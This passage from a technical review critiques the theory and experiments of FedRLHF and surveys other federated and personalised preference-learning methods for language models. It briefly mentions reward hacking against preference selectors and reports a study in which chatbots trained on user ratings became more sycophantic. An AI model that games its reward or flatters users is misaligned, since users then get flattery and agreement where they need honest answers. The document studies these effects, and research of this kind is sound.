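With the same L and μ, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.3 requires λHₘₐₓ to be at most 0.01. If feedback runs from −1 to 1, a user's strongest complaint can change a reward by only 0.01. Halving the permitted shortfall also halves this maximum change. Tightening the guarantee means giving less weight to the personal part of the reward, which is a drawback for a method meant to personalise.

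Fan and colleagues subtract this penalty, λHₘₐₓ, from the progress made in each round as a "worst-case adjustment". Nothing in the proof requires it, because the objective sums the full rewards Rₖ, which already include the feedback. The lower bound on progress is still valid with the penalty subtracted, but the theorem gives no reason to think that feedback slows training.

The proof has more serious problems. When clients train for several steps on their own, their models drift apart. Fan and colleagues drop the term for this drift by assuming a small learning rate, but the theorem then sets the rate at 1/(Lτ). At that rate, the dropped term is K/L times as large as the noise term they keep, where K is the number of clients. With 10 clients and L = 1, it is ten times as large. Adding clients doesn't shrink the dropped term, so it would have limited the benefit of having more clients.

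The proof also bounds the average shortfall of the policies from different rounds, whereas the theorem is about a single policy with the average of their weights. The first bound implies the second if the objective is concave (shaped like a single smooth hill), but neural networks rarely have concave objectives.

Fan and colleagues also conclude that each client needs to supply less data as more clients join, but their own calculation doesn't support this. They calculate the total amount of data as the number of clients times the number of rounds, and the number of rounds required doesn't depend on the number of clients. Since every client takes part in every round, doubling the clients doubles the total and leaves each client's share unchanged.

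### The trade-off between personal and global performance

A second theorem concerns clients whose policies differ from the global one. Fan and colleagues define a client's personalisation score, Pₖ, as the average KL divergence between the client's policy and the global policy. It is zero if they behave identically. The theorem is

global performance ≥ average performance of the clients' own policies − C × (average of √Pₖ)

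where C = 2√2 × Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)². Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. So if the clients' policies hardly differ from the global policy, the global policy can't do much worse than they do.

A large C makes the theorem less useful. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is between −1 and 1, C is about 283. The total discounted reward then lies between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20. The theorem therefore gives no information once the average of √Pₖ exceeds 20/283, or about 0.07.

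This is a tiny amount of personalisation. If the global policy shows documentaries and thrillers equally often, and every client's policy shows its user's favourite type 55% of the time, the average of √Pₖ is already 0.07. Any client whose recommendations differ noticeably from the global ones is probably outside the range where the theorem is useful. The constant is also slightly too small. Redoing the last steps of the proof gives 4 × Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)², or 400, which lowers the limit to 0.05.

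The proof also requires that no situation be more than twice as common under a client's policy as in the distribution used to define Pₖ. Fan and colleagues assume this, arguing that regular averaging keeps the policies close together. The assumption is least likely to hold for clients with the most unusual tastes.

The theorem defines performance as intrinsic reward only, so a policy that earns slightly less intrinsic reward counts as worse even if its user is much happier with it. This makes the theorem a poor guide to whether personalisation is worthwhile.

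According to a further theorem, as λ increases, personalisation grows in proportion to λ² and global performance falls in proportion to λ. The proof shows only that personalisation can grow no faster than λ² and performance can fall no faster than λ, so neither has to change at all. If all users gave the same feedback, for instance, raising λ would give nobody a reason to depart from the global policy.

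### Predicting film ratings

Fan and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used a small MovieLens dataset of 100,836 ratings from 610 users, from which they picked 10 users at random to be the clients. The task was to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. Each client trained for five passes in each of five rounds, and the server averaged the models, giving more weight to clients with more ratings.

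A program simulated the human feedback by adding random noise to the user's real rating, then returning −1 if the model's prediction was more than half a star too high, +1 if it was more than half a star too low, and 0 otherwise. The program also compared pairs of films and corrected the model for ranking them in the wrong order. Each client trained a reward model on this feedback and updated its policy with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action.

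The values −1 and +1 make sense as corrections to a prediction, but they would be strange as the feedback H in the reward formula, since a policy that maximised them would learn to predict ratings that were too low. All the feedback came from ratings already in the dataset, so the experiment tests whether the system can recover known ratings. It doesn't test how the system would respond to people's actual reactions. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because its proof assumes training with policy gradients, which the experiment doesn't use.

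Average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over the five rounds, averaged over five runs, but results varied widely between clients. Fan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the system ranked each user's films. The correlation is 1 if the predicted order matches the user's own and about 0 if the two are unrelated. By the last round, it ranged from 0.06, hardly better than a random ranking, to 0.61.

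Fan and colleagues report a global accuracy of 77.7% and describe it as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies. But they report that those ranged from 55.5% to 75.3% in the final round, and a weighted average can't be higher than the highest value, so they must have calculated some of these figures differently.

The evaluation also lacks a simple baseline. A program that always predicted "four stars or more" would be right 75% of the time for a user who gives three quarters of films that rating. A ranking by general popularity would match many users' tastes fairly well without being personalised.

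In an appendix, Fan and colleagues repeat the experiment with 50 clients and report the results in charts. Average accuracy again rose steadily, and so did the median rank correlation. The clients' accuracies spread further apart during training, and Fan and colleagues interpret this as increasing personalisation. But a shared model can also produce this pattern if it gets better for people with common tastes and stays poor for everyone else. To show personalisation, they would need to compare what the clients' models predict for the same user.

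### How the film model knew who the user was

The film model takes the user's identifier as an input and looks up 50 numbers for that user. Some of the personalisation may therefore come from this input, as in ordinary recommenders, and would exist without federated RLHF.

According to the appendix, the server averaged the clients' models, with weights based on each client's number of ratings. Fan and colleagues mention no exception for the users' lists, so the averaging presumably included them.

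If so, the personal part of the model would have learned more slowly. Only Ana's phone holds her ratings, so only her phone trains her list. The other nine phones send back their copies of it unchanged. Suppose one number in Ana's list starts at 0 and should be 1. Her phone moves it to 1, but if all ten clients have equal weight, the average is 0.1. In the next round her phone moves it to 1 again, and the average rises to 0.19. After five rounds it is 0.41. With 50 clients it would be only 0.10 after five rounds, so the system would learn less about each person as more people joined.

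Federated collaborative filtering avoids this problem by never averaging the users' lists and keeping each one on its user's device, where it can fit that user straight away. Averaging the lists also means sending them to the server, which weakens the privacy that keeping the ratings on the phone was meant to protect.

### Writing film reviews

In the other experiment, five clients jointly trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Fan and colleagues divided 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDb between the clients, which stood for competing review platforms. A program that detects whether a text is positive or negative took the place of human judges. Client k's reward was

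Rₖ = λₖ × positivity + (1 − λₖ) × fluency

with λₖ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the five clients. They therefore differed in how much they valued positive reviews, but none of them wanted negative ones. This is a much milder disagreement than the one between Ana and Ben.

The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds in the only experiment that compares FedRLHF with ordinary RLHF on pooled data. Pooled training did slightly better at first, but FedRLHF overtook it after about 1,500 samples. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the clients' data and to averaging, which they say reduces overfitting. They used only one random seed, so the difference could be due to chance. The result is reasonable evidence that federated training worked about as well as pooled training on this task, but not that it works better.

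The paper also tracks the two parts of the reward separately, using 30 fixed prompts for each client. For the client with λₖ = 0.9, positivity rose the most and fluency fell noticeably. For the client with λₖ = 0.1, fluency stayed stable while positivity fluctuated. This is the best evidence in the paper that the clients' models adapted to their own rewards, because it shows the models' behaviour changing in the expected directions. The evidence would be stronger with more than one run and the same prompts for every client.

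The final global model may not suit every client. The five values of λₖ average 0.5, so if the clients' prompts are similar, the global objective is the same as the middle client's. Suppose one review scores 0.9 for positivity and 0.3 for fluency, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. The global objective scores them 0.60 and 0.55, which ranks the more positive review higher. The client with λₖ at 0.1 scores them 0.36 and 0.67, and so strongly prefers the other review.

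Fan and colleagues ran both experiments on a single graphics card, with software that simulated communication between separate machines. In a real deployment, every client would send a full set of weight changes in each round. Their version of GPT-2 has about 137 million weights, so each set would take up roughly 550 megabytes at four bytes per weight. That may be acceptable for review platforms, but it would be a burden for phones.

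### Is FedRLHF personalised?

In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) argue that the analysis of FedDPO, a federated version of DPO, assumes all clients end up with a single policy, which fundamentally conflicts with the differences in people's preferences. The same objection applies to FedRLHF's algorithm, since its stated output is one set of global weights.

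Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the server sends every client the same weights, but say that personalisation comes from each client adapting those weights to its own reward. They add that clients can "in practice" keep some fine-tuned weights or personal embeddings of their own.

Both descriptions are accurate, but at different moments. In the earlier FedAvg example, Ben has a personal model during local training, when his phone's weight reaches 0.1. At the start of the next round, his phone replaces that weight with the average, 0.70, and if training stops there, he keeps 0.70. FedRLHF's algorithm doesn't include local training after the final average or exclude any weights from averaging.

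Kim (2026) found in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* that one global reward model can be a better starting point for personal models than several global ones, provided each client then does enough fine-tuning. A single global model can therefore be a reasonable choice, but the personalisation then comes from fine-tuning, which FedRLHF leaves optional, and the convergence theorem applies only to the global policy.

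The swap test that Zhang and colleagues used for PFedRec could help to show how personal FedRLHF's models are. If the client that values positivity most did better with its own model than with another client's or the global one, its model would be personal in a useful sense. Fan and colleagues don't report this test or the personalisation scores from their own theorem, and use rank correlations instead. But a high correlation only means that the predictions fit the user, which a shared model can also achieve for someone with ordinary tastes.

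### Comparisons nobody ran

Fan and colleagues criticised P-RLHF, personalised reward models and Group Robust Preference Optimization for needing pooled data, but they didn't test FedRLHF against any of them. A developer who is free to pool feedback therefore has no evidence about how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using FedRLHF. The paper also doesn't compare FedRLHF with federated collaborative filtering or PFedRec, even though both had been tested on MovieLens data and keep part of each user's model on the device. Fan and colleagues didn't try setting λ to zero either, which would have shown whether the simulated feedback improved the predictions at all.

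The most useful missing comparison is with a separate model for each client, trained only on that client's ratings. MovieLens users have an average of 165 ratings, which may be enough for a simple personal model. Without this comparison, there is no way to tell whether training with the other nine clients helped or hurt the client with 55.5% accuracy.

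## Federated methods that give each user a model of their own

FedRLHF averages all the clients' weights, so a client has a personal model only if it trains again after the last round of averaging. Developers can instead keep part of the model, or the final stage of training, out of the averaging. Four methods published in 2026 use versions of this approach for language models. They build on earlier federated methods designed to produce one model that everybody could accept.

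### Methods that look for agreement

The simplest method is FedDPO, which *OpenFedLLM* (2024) introduced. Each client trains a copy of the language model on its own comparisons with the DPO loss, and the server averages the copies into one global model. Averaging suits cases where most people want the same answer, as in *OpenFedLLM*'s example of refusing to tell a user how to make a bomb. The survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) calls this stage of federated training underexplored, and describes FedDPO as more practical than RLHF because RLHF needs a reward model first.

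Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, reduce the work clients do by having each one train only a binary selector, which picks which of two answers the client would prefer. In their basic method, FedBis, the server combines the clients' selectors into one and uses it to improve the language model.

FedBiscuit, their extended version, trains several selectors. Every selector first gets a few rounds of basic training. Each client then tests all of them on its own comparisons, and the server uses the losses to group the clients. Each group then trains its own selector. Wu and colleagues report that both methods make the model's writing more professional and readable. Having several selectors may also make reward hacking harder, because an answer that exploits one selector's mistakes still has to be chosen by the others. But FedBiscuit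 uses all the selectors to train one language model. In the example of the divided film audience, it could learn that 40% of users prefer film B, but the resulting policy still could not identify those users.

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained a model to predict how groups of people answer the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The model takes several questions, along with the share of a group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for another question. Although this method also averages all the model's weights, the model can make different predictions for different groups because each group's past answers are an input. A new group only has to supply some examples of its answers.

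Each group was a client in the training, except for the 40% held out for testing. On the held-out groups, the federated model's predictions were about 4% better than those of a model trained on pooled data. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds of communication instead of 1,180 passes through the pooled data. But each client trained for six passes per round, or 3,804 in total, so federated training took about three times as much computation per group.

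### Combining the groups' scores

A predictor of this kind can act as a reward model. The same researchers used predictors this way later in 2025 in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, with each country in the survey as a client. The server's language model answers some questions, each country scores the answers with its own predictor, and the server combines the scores into one reward for training. The researchers compared four ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule of their own.

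The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly so far. If h is a country's past score, its weight is

α = exp((1 − h) / 0.1) / (sum of the same quantity over all countries)

and the combined reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(α × r), where r is the country's new score. If two countries have past scores of 0.9 and 0.7, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

However, the rule applies these weights only when a fairness index of the countries' scores is below 0.9. Otherwise, it takes a plain average. The index is 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. An answer that scores 0.9 in one country and 0.5 in the other has an index of 0.92, so the rule would treat this large gap as fair and take a plain average.

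This may be why the rules often gave similar results. In the runs that rewarded cosine similarity between the language model's predicted shares and those from each country's predictor, results were also compared on a related measure, the Wasserstein distance, and all four rules had the same average distance (0.05) and the same fairness index (0.99). On a measure of how well the model ranked the answers, the adaptive rule and the plain average had the same average score (0.28) and the same score for the worst-served country (0.19), as would happen if the adaptive rule had been taking a plain average.

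The differences were larger when the model had to rank four answers by popularity and the reward depended on how many places it got right. The adaptive rule had the highest average score, 0.61, against 0.58 for the plain average. But for the worst-served country, it scored 0.45 and the plain average scored 0.47. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did best for the worst-served group, but the figure they quote for that group, 0.61, is the rule's average score in their results table. The evidence that the adaptive rule protects badly served groups is therefore weak. Every country ends up with the same model, whichever rule the server uses.

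### A shared adapter and private heads

In *FedPDPO*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) first measured how much differences between clients' data harm DPO. They used pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, in 11 programming languages. DPO picked the secure program 87.2% of the time when clients had similar data and 80.3% when their data differed. The size of this loss is uncertain, because federated DPO scored 84.1% in the main experiments with one language per client.

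Their remedy, FedPDPO, starts from a language model that stays fixed and adds four trainable parts:

- A LoRA adapter, which all clients share. LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B × A. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.
- A private "bottleneck" adapter, which compresses the model's internal features and expands them again, adjusting them to suit the client.
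- A private output head, which turns those features into a probability for each possible next word.
- A private reward head, which gives the whole answer a single score.

In each round, a client trains its private parts with the shared adapter fixed, then trains the shared adapter with the private parts fixed. It sends only the shared adapter to the server.

FedPDPO adds the private reward head's gap between two answers to the gap that DPO derives from the language model's probabilities:

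combined gap = DPO's gap + w × s × (reward head's gap)

Here s puts the two gaps on the same scale, and w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, which gives the private head more influence. If DPO's gaps average 0.5 in size and the reward head's average 2.5, s is 0.2. Then a pair with a DPO gap of −0.2, which slightly favours the wrong answer, and a reward head gap of 3 has a combined gap of 0.4 when w is 1.

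With ten clients and a dataset of film reviews, FedPDPO chose the preferred text 85.2% of the time, against 80.4% for the best other federated method. This was its largest gain. Accuracy fell to 81.9% without the reward head and to 82.4% without the bottleneck adapter. These tests use only the language model's probabilities, so the reward head must have helped by changing how the other parts trained.

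The clients in these experiments did not disagree, however. In the film-review data, the preferred text is always the more positive one, and the clients differ in how obvious the contrast is. In the programming data, every client prefers secure code. In another experiment, where one client held question-answering tasks, one held Python tasks and one held instruction-following tasks, FedPDPO scored 73.4% on average, against 70.6% for the best alternative. These are good tests of whether a method can handle different subject matter, but they don't show whether it could serve two people who want opposite answers to the same question.

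It is also unclear how much the clients gained from each other. With the smaller of the two language models in the experiments, each client trained about 39 million weights and shared only 0.3 million of them. Zhu and colleagues say their results show the advantage of federated training over training in isolation, but they don't report results for a client trained alone. The three clients in the last experiment had thousands of comparisons each, so they might have done well on their own.

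### A private adapter on a shared model

Jiang and Sarkar made the opposite choice in their method, pFedDPO, which keeps the LoRA adapter private and shares the large model underneath it. Both train at the same time on the client's comparisons, but only the changes to the large model go to the server.

In the earlier FedAvg example, the average weight of 0.70 suited neither Ana, whose phone had learned 0.9, nor Ben, whose phone had learned 0.1. Keeping 0.70 as the shared weight and adding a private correction of +0.2 on Ana's phone and −0.6 on Ben's would give each of them the model they want. A LoRA adapter corrects many weights at once in this way, although it can make only a limited range of corrections.

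Jiang and Sarkar argue that private adapters should also make the shared model easier to train. They measure disagreement between clients by how far each client's gradient (the direction in which it would change the shared weights) is from the average gradient:

κ² = average over clients of ‖average gradient − client's gradient‖²

For a fixed step size, the error bound for ordinary FedDPO contains a term proportional to κ² that more training can't remove. The bound for pFedDPO can replace this with a smaller quantity, the disagreement that remains after each client's adapter has absorbed as much as it can. However, it also has an extra term that depends on how far the adapters are from being fully trained. A larger adapter can absorb more disagreement but may take longer to train, so an intermediate size is best.

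The reduction is not guaranteed, because it depends partly on the clients' adapters changing the model in similar directions, and adapters trained separately may not. The adapters in the experiments were also attached only to the attention layers, so they couldn't absorb disagreement about the model's other weights.

In an experiment with Reddit comments, measured disagreement fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that some of this fall would have happened anyway as training progressed. They suggest isolating the adapters' effect by measuring disagreement with the adapters on and off at the same point in training.

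Personalisation made little difference to accuracy. On the Reddit data, pFedDPO predicted about 80% of choices correctly and ordinary FedDPO about 82%. On a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the figures were about 95% and 92%. These accuracies are for the training pairs, so they don't show how well either method predicts new choices. Each of the five clients had 120 pairs, assigned at random. The clients therefore had no systematic difference in taste, and their private adapters had little to capture except chance differences between their samples.

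Sharing the large model also uses a lot of bandwidth. Each client uploads changes to about 82 million weights per round, or roughly 330 megabytes at four bytes per weight. FedPDPO's shared adapter for the same language model is about 1.2 megabytes.

### A user variable that borrows from other clients

FedPDPO and pFedDPO store private weights for each client. FedVPA-GP instead describes each client with a hidden variable z, a list of 32 numbers. It adapts Variational Preference Learning (VPL) to federated training. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce the method in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*.

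VPL's variable z can collapse, giving every user the same uninformative distribution. Koo and colleagues expect this to be worse in federated training, because each client has little data, all of it reflecting its own kind of preference. The penalty that pulls z towards a standard bell curve can then outweigh the information in the client's comparisons.

Their main remedy is to replace the standard bell curve with a mixture of other clients' distributions:

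p(z) = w₁ × N(μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂ × N(μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each N is the bell curve of a client from the previous round. The weights w are private, and each client learns to give more weight to clients like itself. Suppose z is a single number, and a client's curve is centred on 2 with a variance of 1. Its penalty under the standard bell curve is 2. If the mixture gives equal weight to similar clients centred on 2 and opposite ones centred on −2, the penalty is about 0.63. It falls to zero if the client learns to give the similar clients all the weight. A client can therefore have unusual tastes without a large penalty, as long as other clients share them.

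A further term in the loss keeps different types of client apart. The server sorts the clients into equal-sized clusters by average z, and training pulls each client's z towards a reference point for its cluster. The reference points are meant to lie at right angles to each other. The experiments used two clusters.

The clients jointly train a selector that takes z as an input. The server then trains one policy, which also takes z as an input, on the selector's choices between the policy's own answers. The clients' comparisons remain local, but the server receives the mean and variance of each client's z.

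Koo and colleagues ran the test on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. Half the clients held only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half held only harmlessness comparisons. The figures below show how often a version of GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, Qwen-2 0.5B. FedVPL is a federated version of VPL without the two remedies.

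| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 48% | 77% | 41% | 67% |
| FedBiscuit | 49% | 75% | 42% | 69% |
| FedVPL | 62% | 85% | 53% | 77% |
| FedVPA-GP | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |

FedVPA-GP did best throughout, but with ten clients FedVPL achieved most of the same improvement over FedBiscuit. This is odd because Koo and colleagues say that FedVPL's variable collapses. A fully collapsed variable contains no information about the client, so FedVPL should then do about as well as a method with a shared reward. Either the collapse was partial or something other than personalisation raised the scores.

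The formula for the selector gives another reason for doubt. When the selector compares answers A and B, it calculates

scores for A and B = (scores from the shared model) + f(z)

The correction f(z) depends on the client but not on the answers. Suppose the shared model scores a helpful answer 1 and a cautious answer 0, and a client's correction adds 0 to the answer in position A and 2 to the one in position B. If the helpful answer comes first, the totals are 1 and 2, and the selector picks the cautious answer. If the order is reversed, the totals are 0 and 3, and it picks the helpful one. With a fixed z for each client, the formula can represent a preference for the first or second position, but not for caution. z can carry information about the answers if the encoder recomputes it for each pair, but the encoder then needs to know which answer the client chose. Unless the software differs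 from the published formula, it's hard to see how the selector could train the policy to follow a particular client's preferences.

GPT-4's judgments are inconclusive. The published prompt has it choose the response that is "more helpful and harmless", without distinguishing the two qualities, so a model that improved in general would also score well. Each evaluation used at most 30 answers, and with a sample of that size, chance typically moves a win rate by about nine points, more than the gap between FedVPL and FedVPA-GP.

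A new client doesn't need to train anything, because the encoder produces z from the client's comparisons. In a separate test, FedVPA-GP's win rates were 65% and 94% for clients who had taken part in training, and 63% and 91% for clients who hadn't. FedVPL's win rates fell from 56% and 84% to 49% and 75%.

### A starting point for each cluster

Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, train an "aligner", a model that rewrites a chatbot's answer to suit the user. Their method, Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), first uses federated training to find a good starting point for each cluster of clients. Personalisation comes last, when a new client joins a cluster and adapts that cluster's starting point using 20 examples.

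Each client weights objectives such as helpfulness and safety by their importance to the user. Training aims to make the weighted losses equal, so an objective with twice the weight of another should end up with half the loss. If a client gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the aligner's current losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the weighted losses are 0.35 and 0.45. Safety is therefore the client's "bottleneck", the objective that most needs work, even though helpfulness has the higher weight.

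APO first groups clients whose weighted losses rank in the same order, then splits these groups by how each client's losses need to change. Two clients with different priorities can therefore end up in the same group if the model currently has to improve in the same way for both.

Training within a cluster has two phases. In the first, each client computes a change to the model that brings its weighted losses closer together. The change must not worsen the bottleneck objective, but it may slightly worsen others for a while. The server then averages the clients' changes. In the second phase, each client takes three training steps from the shared starting point using a small sample of its data, and the server moves the starting point towards the average of the results. This phase aims to find a model that performs well after a little personal training, though another model may perform better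 without that training.

To measure what the second phase adds, Yang and colleagues compared APO with a baseline they call FedAvg, which has only the first phase. Clients adapted both models with the same 20 examples. A separate reward model scored the answers on each objective, and the final score, from 0 to 1, weighted the objectives by the client's priorities. With a version of Llama, APO scored 0.83 and FedAvg 0.76 on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers to instructions, the scores were 0.79 and 0.74.

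The second comparison may overstate how well APO did. APO's score of 0.79 matches its average "best" score in a separate test of clustering methods, where its ordinary average was 0.72. If FedAvg's 0.74 is an ordinary average, APO did slightly worse. In the clustering test, grouping clients by their stated priorities gave an average of 0.70, so the more elaborate grouping added only 0.02.

Yang and colleagues also compared joint training with training alone. For 15 clients with 20 examples each, a measure of how well the models covered different trade-offs between objectives was 0.73 when the clients trained alone and 0.82 when they trained together. This is more direct evidence that joint training helps than the other three papers provide, though it comes from a small preliminary test.

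### Who the users were

The four methods differ in what they ask of a new user:

| Method | Shared | Private | What a new user must do | "Users" in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPDPO | LoRA adapter | Bottleneck adapter, output head, reward head | Train the private parts | Parts of a film-review dataset, programming languages, or whole datasets |
| pFedDPO | Large language model | LoRA adapter | Train an adapter | Five random samples from each of two datasets |
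| FedVPA-GP | Selector, policy, and a summary of each client's z | Comparisons, weights on other clients | Run the encoder on some comparisons | Clients with either helpfulness or harmlessness data |
| APO | A starting point for each cluster | The adapted model | State priorities and train on 20 examples | Random samples with assigned priorities |

None of the "users" in these experiments was an individual person with their own history of choices. Dividing HH-RLHF into helpfulness and harmlessness data creates a difference between clients that may not exist between people, since one person can want answers that are both helpful and harmless. The APO experiments gave each of 131 simulated clients 50 randomly selected items from Chatbot Arena. Real people made the original choices, but the random division did not keep each person's choices together.

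PRISM, one of the datasets Bose and colleagues used to test LoRe, offers better data because it records who gave each rating. Researchers could treat each participant as a client to test whether these methods can cope with the differences between real people and with how little feedback most of them give.

None of the experiments involved recommendation either. FedDPO, FedBis and FedBiscuit train models that write text, PluralLLM and the comparison of aggregation rules used survey questions, and the four personal methods dealt with text or computer code. FedPDPO's experiment with film reviews came closest to recommending films, but its model learned to favour positive text, whereas a recommender would have to predict which film a particular person wants to watch. Researchers could test this by treating each viewer as a client and turning viewing records into comparisons, as Bayesian Personalised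 Ranking does.

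## How much feedback a personal model needs

Researchers disagree about how much feedback a personal model needs. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues beat a shared reward with only five comparisons from a new user. LoRe's users on PRISM supplied about four comparisons each, and APO adapted its models with 20 examples. Sceptics doubt that so few answers reflect much real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must ask whether an annotator has stable preferences before fitting a reward to that annotator.

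### Disagreement determines the gain

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting users' choices:

- a general-purpose reward model with no further training
- a shared reward trained on everyone's choices
- a shared model that sees the user's ID in front of the prompt
- a separate reward model for each user
- a reward-model version of P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user from pooled data
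- Variational Preference Learning (VPL)
- Group Preference Optimization, which trains a small network to predict a person's choices from a few examples
- a language model whose prompt contains the user's three most relevant past comparisons

The experiments used three datasets. The first, P-SOUPS, is the synthetic data from *Personalized Soups*. It has six users with directly opposed preferences; for example, some prefer concise answers and others prefer informative ones. The second uses eight existing reward models as its users, an approach from Zollo, Siah and colleagues' *PersonalLLM* (2024). The third contains choices by real people, the five who annotated the most TL;DR summaries.

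The table shows how often each user sided with the majority, and how accurately three of the methods predicted choices when they had the most training data:

| Data | Users' agreement with the majority | Shared reward | Separate models | P-RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, the users' preferences cancel out, so the shared reward did no better than guessing, and the P-RLHF version beat it by 37 points. On TL;DR, where the annotators mostly agreed with each other, the P-RLHF version beat the shared reward by only four points, and separate models did slightly worse than the shared reward.

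With only 1,000 training comparisons, separate models reached 74% on both synthetic datasets, compared with 50% and 68% for the shared reward. On TL;DR they scored 56%, compared with 59% for the shared reward. It is unclear from the paper whether these counts are per user or for all users together. Noise may explain part of the difference between the synthetic datasets and TL;DR. A simulated user never contradicts itself, so every answer is accurate evidence of its tastes. Real people sometimes answer inconsistently, so a model needs more of their answers to average out the errors.

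### The user with unusual tastes

One of the PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than random guessing. A separate model for this user predicted 71%, but the P-RLHF version predicted only 57%, even though it beat separate models for six of the other seven users. People with rare tastes get less help from other people's data, so they have to provide more of their own.

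Group Preference Optimization scored 81% for this user but did worse than chance for two others. VPL scored the same as the shared reward for all eight users, which would happen if its user variable had collapsed.

### Costs to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also checked whether training on users' choices damaged the reward model's other abilities. They used RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known right answers. Before this training, the model picked the right answer in 92% of the safety comparisons and 84% of the reasoning ones. Afterwards it scored as follows:

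| Data | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Shared | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | Shared | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Shared | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Separate | 93% | 84% |

This loss seems to come from training on these comparisons, whether or not the model distinguishes between users, since the shared reward lost more than the separate models on every dataset Dong and colleagues tested. They attribute it to personalisation instead, calling it a "personalization tax" and warning that personalisation can make models less safe. Contradictory answers may make the loss worse, since it was largest on P-SOUPS, where the shared reward learned nothing useful about anyone.

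*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real users, found another problem. It invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified version of Llama, one was trained with DPO on all PRISM users' ratings, one used P-RLHF with an embedding for each participant, and one had a description of the participant in its prompt. A language model graded the conversations on ten-point scales. Again, the problem affected the pooled model as well as the personal one. The two chatbots trained on ratings scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. Participants rated chatbots with these traits more highly.

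### Examples in the prompt

The cheapest way to use a few comparisons is to put them in the model's input and leave its weights alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tests this on 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. Each option was a lottery between two foods. A version of GPT-2 saw some earlier choices by people who were not in its training data and predicted their next ones:

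| Earlier choices in the input | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times help because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of such decisions, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap until it reaches a threshold. Count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1. Then

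reward gap = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

When the gap between two options doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of picking the better one rises only from 88% to 98%, a difference that would take many choices to detect. The average response time falls by more than a third, from 0.19 to 0.12 in the model's units.

The paper also proves that a simplified one-layer transformer cannot predict every new person correctly from choices alone, even with unlimited choices. This limit comes from the transformer, which applies one fixed linear rule to everybody's choices, though the paper presents it as a basic limit of yes-or-no feedback. With enough of the same choices, ordinary logistic regression would find the right weights, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

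The snack experiment also makes the task look easier than it is. Participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the model received those ratings as features. It only had to learn from the 16 choices how a person weighs two foods in a lottery, not which foods they like. The "new person" was a small group of participants treated as one person.

### Brief training on the user's own comparisons

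In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reward models can use examples in the prompt without taking into account which answer the user preferred. In a swap test like Kim and Kim's, they reversed the user's choices in the examples for cases the models had predicted correctly. The models changed their predictions only 14% of the time. Telling one model to use the user's choices didn't reliably help.

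Their alternative, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), uses each comparison to adjust a small part of the model's weights. Inside the model, every answer has a list of numbers, k. In a model with one adjusted layer, the score of a new answer changes by an amount proportional to

Σ (k of the chosen answer − k of the rejected answer) · k of the new answer

Suppose the two numbers stand for detail and friendliness, and a user prefers an answer with (3, 1) to one with (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), so a new answer with (3, 0) gains 6 units and one with (0, 3) loses 3. If the user had preferred the other answer, the changes would be −6 and +3. Reversing the labels therefore always reverses the adjustment. In the swap test, P-TTT changed its predictions 78% of the time.

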